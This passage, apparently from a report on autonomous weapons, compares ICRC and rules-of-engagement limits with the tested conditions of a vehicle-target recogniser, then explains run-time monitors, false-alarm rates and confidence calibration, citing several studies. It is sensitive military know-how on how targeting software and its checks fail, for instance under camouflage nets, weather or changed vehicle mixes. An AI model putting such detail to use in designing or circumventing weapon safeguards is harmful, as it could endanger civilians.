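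The two positions differ less in practice than they appear to. The ICRC also holds that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers must still cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* likewise rejects earlier human input as a substitute for control during use. On any of these views, the commander needs tight limits before launch and a way to check afterwards.

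### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes human supervision and limits on the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situation of use. While item 7 is in force, an operator approves the attack, so the example weapon falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The comparison below therefore assumes that a commander has removed item 7.

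The ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The recogniser's target class qualifies, but a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed would not, because fleeing civilians may drive the same model. A technical limit on targets has a different purpose, which is to exclude objects the software may not recognise. The recogniser's list therefore excludes a tank under a camouflage net, although the tank is still a lawful target.

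Limits on duration and area have no direct technical counterpart. If conditions stay the same, the recogniser is as accurate in the fourth hour as in the first. The ICRC's concern is that the commander's assessment goes out of date, and that this becomes more likely as the area and the period grow. Suppose (the figure is invented) that a group of civilians enters any given square kilometre once in 100 hours on average. For Box K over 90 minutes, the expected number of arrivals is:

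0.01 × 12 × 1.5 = 0.18

If groups arrive independently, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − e^(−0.18), or about 16%. Halving both the area and the time reduces that chance to about 4%.

The ICRC's proposal is much stricter than the recogniser's list on the situation limit, which would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects. Box K contains two farmsteads, so on a literal reading the limit would exclude it even when both are empty and the weapon stays 300 m away. Applied that strictly, the limit would rule out most farmland, and a government that wanted the weapon for land warfare would probably reject it. The ICRC responds that armed forces already use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent. That fairly describes ship defences, but it is less reassuring for loitering weapons, which the ICRC itself lists among the developments that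 may erode current restraint.

The legal and technical limits do not replace each other. An attack on an empty, snow-covered plain can satisfy the ICRC's limits on target, area, time and civilians even if nobody has tested the recogniser in snow. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable use would cover this case, because the ICRC expects users to understand how weather, time of day and enemy countermeasures affect the weapon. A validity envelope is one of the few ways to demonstrate this.

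### Self-defence

Mission ROE do not generally limit the right to defend against an actual or imminent attack, though some countries let commanders restrict it. Cole and colleagues describe self-defence as necessary and proportional force, used when peaceful alternatives have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough.

A unit under fire in Box K may therefore have authority that the order does not mention, but that authority does not make the recogniser work any better in fog. A search is also poorly suited to self-defence, because the weapon may attack the first vehicle that matches the target class rather than the one shooting. A sensible clause would let the unit use the weapon in self-defence only against a particular vehicle that a soldier has seen attacking and whose position the soldier has reported. Without such a clause, units could easily cite self-defence to bypass every limit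 in the order.

### Coalition forces with different rules

Coalition partners often have different ROE because their laws, treaties and policies differ. Cole and colleagues prefer negotiation to adopting common rules that merely reflect the most cautious member, and they recommend that partners tell each other about any differences that remain. A chart of each country's rules helps a commander see which unit may do what.

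For a learned model, the chart needs columns for the software version and its tested limits. Two countries could have the same ROE and the same type of weapon, but one may have retrained its recogniser on desert images. A commander who compared only the ROE would treat the two weapons as interchangeable.

Different identification rules can also cause problems at the boundary between two countries' units. Suppose one country accepts identification by thermal imaging, while its neighbour requires a person to see the target. If the first country's recogniser reports a vehicle on the neighbour's side, the neighbour cannot attack on that report alone. The Sanremo menu includes a rule that forbids using information from a named force or source to identify targets. A partner could apply this rule to a recogniser whose test results it has not seen.

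### When the ROE change during a mission

Commanders should review ROE continuously, and Cole and colleagues provide standard messages for requesting, authorising and implementing changes. When the rules change, a weapon already in the air still carries mission data that reflect the old ones. If the government narrows the authorised area at 06:30, someone must send the new boundary over the data link or order "hold". Without a link, the weapon could keep using the old boundary until 07:30, which is another reason for short time windows.

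The safest practice is to apply a stricter rule immediately and a looser one only from the next launch. A hold takes one short message, but a wider area or a new target class requires new mission data, a new comparison with the tested conditions and a new search for civilians. A crew that tries to do all that while a weapon is in flight is likely to make mistakes.

### The US targeting doctrine of April 2026

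The only public edition of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine dates from 2018. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter in the unpublished April 2026 revision envisions a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems.

That change would reverse the effect of item 7. Under the example order, an operator who looks away for ten seconds delays an attack, but if the operator only monitors, the attack goes ahead. The operator would catch fewer errors at the last moment, so the limits on weather, area and civilians would have to prevent more of them beforehand.

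The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying them. Under an appendix, commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the ROE, whatever automated tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement describes current practice rather than the future envisaged in the new chapter. Bloomberg's account mentions no requirement that orders state the conditions in which a model has been tested.

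## Detecting during a mission that conditions have changed

In the example order for Box K, a duty officer checks the weather at launch and every 15 minutes afterwards. A heavy shower can cross the box between checks, and a weather check won't reveal a thermal net that an enemy crew has hung over its vehicle. Two kinds of run-time monitor on the weapon can look for such changes continuously. A *condition monitor* measures declared conditions such as position, range, rain and visibility, and compares them with the written limits. An *input monitor* compares the camera's image with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

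| Change during the mission | Condition monitor | Input monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Range grows to 2.5 km | alarm | possible alarm |
| Weapon drifts over similar farmland outside the box | alarm | no alarm |
| Heavy rain at the target, dry air at the weapon | no alarm | possible alarm |
| Excavator enters the search area | no alarm | possible alarm |
| Recogniser misclassifies an ordinary image | no alarm | usually no alarm |

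In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built both kinds of monitor for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Their condition monitor checks the aircraft's distance, approach path and tilt. To create test cases, they added fog, blur, noise and extra brightness to the pictures but left the position data unchanged, so the condition monitor could not detect these changes. The system's ODD also required clear daylight, but the data contained no weather readings, so the monitor did not check that requirement.

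### Sensing the declared conditions

The weapon can check six of the eighteen lines in the recogniser's list (terrain, time, navigation signals, range, look-down angle and camera) with a clock, a stored map, a navigation receiver and its own records. Four more lines (snow cover, visibility, rain and smoke) are harder to check, because the weapon's instruments sample the air around it, while the target may be 2 km away. The other eight lines concern the vehicles on the ground, and no simple instrument can detect whether a vehicle is a decoy.

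A camera might cover part of this gap. A vision-language model is a network that takes an image and a written question and answers in words. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether such models could recognise ODD conditions on roads without special training. They collected ten pictures for each of 232 conditions and objects, including road markings, signs and types of weather. When GPT-4o received all 232 names in one list, it found the labelled condition in 40% of the pictures. The researchers raised this to 73% by dividing the list among five specialised prompts with step-by-step instructions, which took more than 24,000 tokens (word fragments) of text per picture. They then gave the same prompts to four models:

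| Model | Labelled conditions found | Weather only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 77% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 32% |

Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for an on-board sensor that works alone, and recommend the models for offline tasks such as checking a route in advance. The weather scores come from only 120 pictures, so the gap between 69% and 77% is about ten pictures. Each picture had one label, so the test could not measure how often a model reported conditions that were absent. A separate test did measure this, on street scenes with fewer, more common types of object. GPT-4o found 92% of the objects, and 82% of its reports were correct. Gemini found 98%, and 71% of its reports were correct.

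The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the recogniser's tested limit is 2 mm/h of rain, and a correct answer of "moderate rain" doesn't show whether the rain exceeds that limit. The pictures were also ordinary photographs, mostly taken in daytime, whereas the weapon has a thermal camera and also flies at night.

A learned monitor can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves neural out-of-distribution detectors out of its method because each would need its own training, its own safety evidence and its own ODD. The same is true of a vision-language model used as a rain sensor. A simple rule such as "range below 2 km" is much easier to verify, so the weapon should use rules wherever it has a reliable measurement.

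### Comparing an image with the training data

The simplest input monitors measure overall properties of the image. Dario and colleagues measure brightness, colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges, and raise an alarm if any of the four falls outside the range that covers nearly all training images. If each check wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images, and the errors are independent, about 4% of ordinary images will fail at least one check. Fog over the whole field changes these properties, but a net over one vehicle barely affects them.

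More sensitive methods use values from inside the recognition network. One of the best known is the maximum softmax score. A network that distinguishes K classes computes one number for each, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax formula converts these into shares that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

The monitor raises an alarm if the largest share is below a threshold. With three classes and outputs of 5, 2 and 1, the largest share is 0.94. With outputs of 2, 1.5 and 1, it is 0.51, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag that image. The method needs almost no extra computation, but it fails whenever the network is confidently wrong. For the example recogniser, which has a single target class and a score s, the nearest equivalent is the larger of s and 1 − s. An excavator wrongly scored 0.95 as a target would pass this check.

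The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's *features*, the list of numbers in its last layer before the classification. Engineers run the training images through the network and calculate the average feature vector μ_c for each class c. They also calculate a matrix Σ that describes how much the features vary around these averages and how they vary together. For a new image with features φ, the monitor computes the distance to each class and keeps the smallest:

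d = min over c of √((φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c))

The matrix gives less weight to differences in directions where the training images vary a lot. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4, an image that differs from the average by 4 in only the first feature has a distance of 4, but the same difference in only the second gives a distance of 1. The method assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud. If the target class formed two clouds, one for flank views and one for views from above, the average would lie in the empty space between them, and an unfamiliar object there could seem typical.

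Deep nearest neighbours avoids that assumption by comparing the new image with individual training images:

1. Run n training images through the network and scale each feature vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. For each vector, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the others.
3. Sort these distances and choose a threshold that only a small share α of them exceed. With 10,000 images and α = 1%, the threshold is the 9,900th smallest distance.
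4. Scale the new image's features in the same way, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

By design, this method raises an alarm for about 1% of images that resemble the training data.

Dario and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, none of the three methods detects unfamiliar inputs, because they all use the network's own outputs or features. An alarm may mean that the image is strange or that the network has misinterpreted an ordinary one. Either is a good reason for a weapon to raise an alarm, but engineers who investigate it afterwards will not know which occurred.

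When a recogniser searches a whole field, a monitor that examines only the boxes the recogniser has marked never examines a vehicle the recogniser missed. Most research concerns images that contain one object to classify, and Dario and colleagues found very few techniques for networks that must also locate the object. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, add that research concentrates on semantic shift, so work on unfamiliar kinds of object, such as excavators, is in effect more advanced than work on changes in appearance caused by rain or nets.

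### Measuring how well a detector works

Researchers usually summarise a detector with its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar images the detector flags against the share of ordinary images it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Suppose three ordinary images score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

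The false-alarm rate at 95% detection describes a single threshold. Engineers lower the threshold until the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images, then measure the share of ordinary images it also flags. Some papers instead set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images and measure the share of unfamiliar ones that pass. A buyer should check which version a supplier has used.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms or miss many unfamiliar images. If the scores of ordinary and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.95, a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images also flags about 25% of ordinary ones. Reducing false alarms to 1% lowers the detection rate to 50%.

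AUROC also depends heavily on which images researchers choose as unfamiliar. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on nine pairs of image sets. One detector, which uses the probability a generative model assigns to an image, scored 0.999 when the ordinary images showed house numbers and the unfamiliar ones showed faces. It scored 0.091 when the ordinary images were small photographs of animals and vehicles and the unfamiliar ones showed house numbers, which means it nearly always ranked the unfamiliar image as the more ordinary one. *Monitizer* (2024) also warns that a detector that works on one kind of unfamiliar input may not work on another. A detector's AUROC on excavators therefore gives little information about how well it would detect nets.

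### The Navy and Air Force study

A detector can separate familiar from unfamiliar images very well and still fail to predict errors. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. The researchers used SAMPLE, the data set of matched simulated and measured radar images of ten MSTAR vehicle types. They trained networks on 806 simulated images with look-down angles of about 13.5 to 16.5 degrees, adding strong random noise to the images. Training with the best noise level raised the share of measured images identified at 17 degrees from 11–26% to 73–92%.

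The researchers trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and selected four of them, A to D, to represent the range of accuracy. They applied deep nearest neighbours, with α = 1% and the noisy simulated images as the reference, to six sets of images. The detector flagged every image in the two sets that contained no vehicles, one of 7,200 photographs of small objects and the other of 7,200 images of pure noise. The table gives its results on the other four sets for k = 1.

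| Images | Network | Flagged | Correct, all | Correct, unflagged | Correct, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise (10,000) | A | 1.6% | 95.7% | 95.9% | 82.7% |
| | B | 1.3% | 93.7% | 94.0% | 69.2% |
| | C | 1.6% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.0% |
| | D | 1.6% | 96.1% | 96.4% | 74.4% |
| Simulated, no noise (1,345) | A | 66.2% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| | B | 92.0% | 91.0% | 83.2% | 91.7% |
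| | C | 48.3% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| | D | 90.6% | 93.5% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Measured, similar angles (1,345) | A | 30.2% | 69.0% | 76.3% | 52.2% |
| | B | 30.3% | 79.9% | 84.7% | 68.6% |
| | C | 15.8% | 81.1% | 82.8% | 72.3% |
| | D | 32.1% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Measured, about 30° (114) | A | 87.7% | 26.3% | 35.7% | 25.0% |
| | B | 88.6% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| | C | 81.6% | 44.7% | 71.4% | 38.7% |
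| | D | 95.6% | 80.7% | 100.0% | 79.8% |

The detector flagged 48% to 92% of the clean simulated images, yet the networks classified 91% to 99% of them correctly. It flagged far fewer of the measured images, and the networks made many more errors on them. Judging danger by the share of images flagged would therefore have ranked the two sets in the wrong order. At the steeper angle, network D had the most flagged images of the four networks and also the highest accuracy. Rainey and colleagues conclude that OOD detection cannot serve as a proxy for a model's performance.

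Their own table shows that the alarms still contain some information. On measured images at similar angles, all four networks were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on flagged images. Network D made 172 errors on that set, and the detector flagged about 96 of them. It missed the other 76 and also flagged about 336 images that the network had classified correctly. A weapon that rejected every flagged image would lose more than a quarter of its correct identifications and still make nearly half of its errors.

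The researchers also checked whether networks with fewer alarms were more accurate. Across all 50 networks, they found a correlation of 0.36 on the measured images at similar angles, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. They found no statistically significant correlation on the other sets.

### How general the finding is

The study is a convincing counterexample to the claim that flagged images are generally misclassified, but it cannot show how often a detector would mislead the crew of a different weapon. It covers ten vehicles, one network design and one detector in detail. The researchers mention similar results with a second detector but have not published them. The steeper-angle set contains only 114 images of two vehicle types, and network D's score of 100% on unflagged images is based on only five images. The researchers also used some of the measured images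 to choose the noise level, so the accuracy reported for the measured set is probably a little too high.

The most striking result depends partly on the choice of reference images. The detector compared clean simulated images with a reference set of heavily noisy ones, so it was likely to flag many of the clean ones as unfamiliar. Adding clean images to the reference set would probably remove most of those alarms.

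A broader experiment supports the conclusion. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) counted how many of a network's errors a hypothetical perfect detector would catch in 54 tests on small photographs. The detector flags every unfamiliar image and no others. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because networks also misclassify familiar images. It did worse when the researchers blurred the images, changed their brightness or altered them to deceive the network, and in those tests it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

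The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images a test contains, and on a mission the share could be far higher. Suppose a network misclassifies 6% of ordinary images, and one image in a hundred shows a new class. The network then makes about seven errors per 100 images, six on ordinary images and one on the new class. The perfect detector catches only the error on the new class, or about 14% of all errors.

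Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend testing monitors on whether they reject wrong answers rather than unfamiliar images, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard. This is the better standard for a weapon too. Applying it requires labelled test images from many conditions, including some that the recogniser handles badly.

Other researchers have found that distance from the training data predicts accuracy quite well. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) compares sets of images using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much the averages and spreads of their features differ. On handwritten digits and natural photographs, the rank correlation between this distance and accuracy was about −0.91, so accuracy was usually lower on more distant sets. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) reports that accuracy correlates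 strongly with how widely a network's answers spread across the classes.

These results are averages over sets of images, but each targeting decision concerns a single vehicle. The 2020 experiment also used many altered versions of the same kind of image, where larger alterations tend to cause more errors, whereas the radar study compared different kinds of images, such as simulated and measured ones. The dispersity method assumes that the new images contain the same classes as the training data, so it does not cover classes absent from training, such as excavators. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images under every kind of shift.

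The two groups of results suggest different uses. A reconnaissance drone could film the search area the day before the mission, and engineers could compare an hour of its images with the training data to decide whether the area needs new trials. An alarm about a single vehicle is weaker evidence that conditions have changed. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that they haven't, and it should never make anyone more confident that the vehicle is a lawful target.

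### False alarms

A monitor that checks ten frames every second and has a 1% false-alarm rate per frame would raise about 6 false alarms a minute, or about 540 during the 90-minute mission over Box K. A crew would soon ignore them, and if each alarm stopped an attack, the weapon could almost never complete one.

One remedy is to act only after the detector flags several frames in a row. If frames were independent, the chance that three given frames in a row were all false alarms would be 0.01³, or one in a million. However, the system would respond more slowly to real changes. The last column below is based on the assumption that the detector flags 30% of frames after a real change, about the share of measured images it flagged for networks A, B and D. If the detector flags each frame with probability p, the average wait for r flagged frames in a row is (1 − pʳ) / ((1 − p)pʳ) frames.

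| Flagged frames required | False alarms in 90 minutes | Average wait after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 0.3 seconds |
| 2 | 5.4 | 1.4 seconds |
| 3 | 0.05 | 5.1 seconds |

A five-second delay in detection matters little if snow has begun to settle, but a weapon diving at 50 m/s covers 250 m in that time. A rule that requires several flagged frames in a row may also miss brief changes. If an excavator is in view for two seconds, the chance of at least one flagged frame is above 99.9%, but the chance of three in a row is 31%. The rule can therefore require more consecutive flagged frames for conditions that change slowly, such as weather, than for objects that may appear just before an attack.

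These figures greatly understate false alarms because frames from one flight are not independent. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of all frames, but a flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. False alarms then come in bursts that last ten frames on average, and a 90-minute mission has about 54 bursts. A burst reaches a third frame with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so about 44 bursts trigger the three-frame rule, compared with the 0.05 false alarms predicted by assuming independence.

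Real alarms are also correlated. If the detector does not flag the excavator from one angle, it will probably miss it in the next frame too, so the wait may be much longer than five seconds. Checking one frame every few seconds makes the results more independent but delays the response further. Combining different measurements is often better, because an image alarm and a rain reading close to the limit are together stronger evidence of a change than two alarms from nearly identical frames. But a weapon that reacts only when both are present would miss every change that only one monitor can detect, such as a net in dry weather.

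Testers can avoid assuming that frames are independent by running the complete alarm rule on recordings of whole flights and counting false alarms per hour. If separate bursts occur independently, a close equivalent of the 3/n rule applies, and 30 hours of flight without a false alarm support, with 95% confidence, a rate below 3/30, or 0.1 per hour. That allows an average of up to 0.15 false alarms per 90-minute mission. Like the recogniser's trials, these flights must cover many sites and days.

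## Reading and calibrating the model's confidence scores

Besides the run-time monitor's alarms, an operator may see the recogniser's score for each box, and will naturally read it as the chance that the box contains the target vehicle. Testers can check whether the scores are accurate as probabilities and adjust them if they aren't. But the adjustments hold only when the conditions and the mix of vehicles are like those in the data the testers used.

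### What a score of 0.95 means

The recogniser gives a score of 0.95 when its output z is about 2.9. An operator can read this as a probability only if the recogniser is calibrated. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) defines perfect calibration with an equation, which for a single target class becomes:

P(target | score = s) = s, for every s

If a calibrated recogniser scores 100 boxes at 0.95, about 95 of them contain the target vehicle. The score does not show which boxes are wrong, which army owns the vehicle, or who is standing beside it.

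Testers also have to decide what counts as a correct detection. Researchers usually divide the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two boxes cover, and accept the detection if this ratio is at least 0.5. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, show that this rule penalises small targets in infrared images from drones. If a detector places a box of 4 by 12 pixels two pixels too far sideways and one pixel too high, the ratio is only 0.30, although the box is still on the person. They also tried a measure based on the distance between the boxes' centres and the difference in their sizes, which accepted 83.8% of the detections that fell below 0.5 and could not have belonged to another person.

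A distant vehicle, though larger than a person, also covers few pixels. An overlap rule could therefore make the recogniser's confidence scores at long range seem too high even when it located the vehicle accurately enough.

### Calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores are from observed accuracy. Testers sort n cases into bands by score. For each band m, which has n_m cases, they compare the share of correct answers with the average score:

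ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − average score_m|

Suppose the recogniser gives 500 boxes a score above 0.5, and testers then establish what each box contains. The figures are invented.

| Score band | Boxes | Average score | Share containing the target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 300 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

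ECE = (100 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.06 + 300 × 0.06) / 500 = 0.052

An error of about five percentage points sounds small. But in the top band the scores imply 12 wrong boxes, and there were 30.

A low ECE can also hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose another 300 boxes have an average score of 0.95, and 285 of them contain the target, so the gap is zero. If 240 of the boxes came from dry weather, with 237 targets, and 60 from rain, with 48 targets, then a score of 0.95 in rain meant an 80% chance of a target. A model with a low ECE isn't necessarily useful, either. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated if it gives every case the same score, equal to the overall share of positive cases.

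Testers should report the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence band, along with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is a weighted average of those gaps. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, tested a small network on MSTAR radar images and found an ECE of only 0.011, but the largest gap in any band was 0.66. A band with few images can have a large gap by chance, so the number of images in each band matters too.

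### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common correction for scores that are too high. Engineers leave the trained network unchanged and divide its outputs by a single number T. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, gives the formula for a network with several classes:

p_c = e^(z_c/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T)

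For the example recogniser this becomes s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)). Engineers choose the T that gives the highest probability to the correct answers in a separate labelled set. A T above 1 moves the recogniser's scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81.

Temperature scaling keeps the boxes in the same order of score, so the recogniser gets no better at telling tanks from tractors. It does change which boxes pass a fixed threshold. With T = 2, a box that scored 0.9 now scores 0.75. A unit that keeps its threshold at 0.9 will therefore receive fewer reports, and the error rates that testers measured before scaling will no longer apply.

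### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible labels. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces it to work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s. With 99 labelled calibration cases and a permitted error rate α of 10%, a simple version works as follows:

1. For each calibration case, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high value means that the model gave the correct label little weight.
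2. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the limit q. For n cases, take the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new image, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is no more than q.

If q is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A box scored 0.95 then has the set {target}. A box scored 0.6 has the set {target, other}, which means that the recogniser has not identified it. The method comes with a guarantee:

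P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any network, even an inaccurate one, but only if the new case is *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's value is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If an enemy unit covers its vehicles with nets and no calibration image shows a net, the new values will tend to be among the largest, and the guarantee no longer holds.

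Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average over all cases. Suppose 20 of 100 vehicles are targets. The sets could contain the correct label for 78 of the 80 other vehicles but only 12 of the 20 targets, and still reach 90% overall. Stricter guarantees also require larger sets. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) notes that at 100% confidence the set contains every possible label, which makes it useless.

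### Abstention

A model abstains when it gives no answer for cases scored below a threshold. Abstention usually raises accuracy and lowers *coverage*, which here means the share of cases the model answers. The 500 invented boxes give this trade-off:

| Minimum score | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 80.4% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 86.0% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 90.0% |

Below the 0.9 threshold, the recogniser abstains by dropping the box, which looks the same to an operator as an empty field. Marking the box "possible vehicle, not identified" would let the operator look again. The score at which a weapon may fire is a separate decision.

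Abstention works only if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones, but unfamiliar objects can also get high scores. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to classify DNA from ten groups of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture that included sixty groups absent from the training data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with scores of 0.9 or higher were correct. Temperature scaling would not solve this for the recogniser, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

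### Calibration in unfamiliar conditions

Engineers need labelled cases to calibrate a model's confidence scores, and they have them mainly for conditions that testers have already covered. In those conditions, a commander can also consult a table of measured error rates. In untested conditions, such as snow, the commander has no such table. The confidence score may then be the only number available, and nobody has checked how often the model is right at each score level there.

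Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of calibration methods under distribution shift in 2019. They distorted the test images from two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. The table gives the median ECE over all the distorted sets and the upper quartile, which the worst quarter of the sets reached or exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
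|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped on the photographs, but in the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 tests the scaled scores were still off by at least 18 points on average. On advertising data, where the researchers randomly replaced some of the inputs, temperature scaling raised the median error from 0.097 to 0.113. An ensemble, which averages the answers of several networks, did best on photographs, though its error also grew as the distortions became stronger.

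Later results on military vehicles are no more encouraging. Lee and Kim trained three networks on MSTAR images with a look-down angle of 15 degrees and tested them at 17 and 30 degrees. Temperature scaling barely helped two of them, lowering the ECE from 0.183 to 0.169 and from 0.0345 to 0.0340. It doubled the third network's ECE, from 0.0105 to 0.0209. That network had classified every validation image correctly, so the fitting procedure could always improve its result by making the scores more extreme, and it reduced T to 0.03. Applied to the example recogniser, that temperature would turn a score of 0.525 into 0.96. Engineers therefore need a calibration set on which the recogniser makes some errors, but a good recogniser makes few in familiar conditions.

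The network with an ECE of 0.183 classified only 76% of the test images correctly, down from 93% one training round earlier, even though its training and validation accuracy was nearly perfect. Its developers could have detected the drop only with labelled images from the new angles. Lee and Kim's correction, which uses information from several layers of the network, reduced the ECE to 0.085 at best. They describe the shift in MSTAR as relatively modest, so larger errors are likely in the field.

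Zhang and Su found that a detector's confidence in an infrared image of a person could change when they moved the person onto a different background. They also compared training on images that kept each person in the original surroundings with training on images that broke this link. For people who stood out least from the background, keeping the link raised the calibration error by 0.023 without reducing detection accuracy, so an accuracy test would have missed the problem. The detector searched for people, but a vehicle recogniser that had learned to rely on gravel, as in the earlier example, could have the same fault.

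Results for conformal prediction on satellite images are somewhat better. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) classified land use and buildings into 62 types across five world regions, with a coverage target of 90%. The sets contained the correct label 88.6% of the time, but coverage was lower in Asia and Europe than elsewhere. The test was fairly mild because the calibration data included all five regions, yet the median set still held about seven labels. A set such as "tank, tractor or excavator" may accurately reflect the model's uncertainty, but it is not enough to justify an attack.

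The effect of weather depends partly on the network. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a study of road scenes, one detector's ECE was already high in clear weather, at 0.438, and rose to 0.579 at night, so darkness caused only part of its error. Detectors of the YOLO family kept a low error throughout. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey, reports that a shift can make scores too low as well as too high, and that the error can vary by class, object size and region. No single correction, such as subtracting ten points in bad weather, will therefore be safe.

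### When the mix of vehicles changes

Scores can also mislead when every image looks familiar. Suppose a recogniser flags 90% of targets and 2% of other vehicles, and a unit uses it in two areas with 1,000 vehicles each. In one area, 1 vehicle in 5 is a target, and in the other, 1 in 200.

| | 1 in 5 | 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 200 | 5 |
| Other vehicles | 800 | 995 |
| Targets flagged | 180 | 4.5 |
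| Other vehicles flagged | 16 | 19.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 92% | 18% |

As in the earlier harvest example, the share of correct flags falls although the error rates stay the same.

The same change alters the meaning of each score. If engineers calibrated the recogniser in the first area, and each type of vehicle looks the same in both, they can convert its scores using odds:

new odds = old odds × (new ratio of targets to others) / (old ratio)

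A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. In the second area, the ratio of targets to others falls from 1:4 to 1:199, so the odds drop to 19 × 4/199, or about 0.38 to 1, which is a probability of only 28%. To be 95% sure there, an operator would need a score of about 0.999. The conversion subtracts about 3.9 from every z, which temperature scaling cannot do because it only divides z. Conformal prediction also fails here. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that the method's guarantee does not hold when the mix of classes changes.

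An input monitor that examines one image at a time will not detect the change, since tractors look the same in both areas. Counting flags over many vehicles could reveal it, because the recogniser would flag about 196 of the 1,000 vehicles in the first area and about 24 in the second. But 24 flags are consistent with anything from no targets to about 16, and that range assumes that the rates of 90% and 2% still hold.

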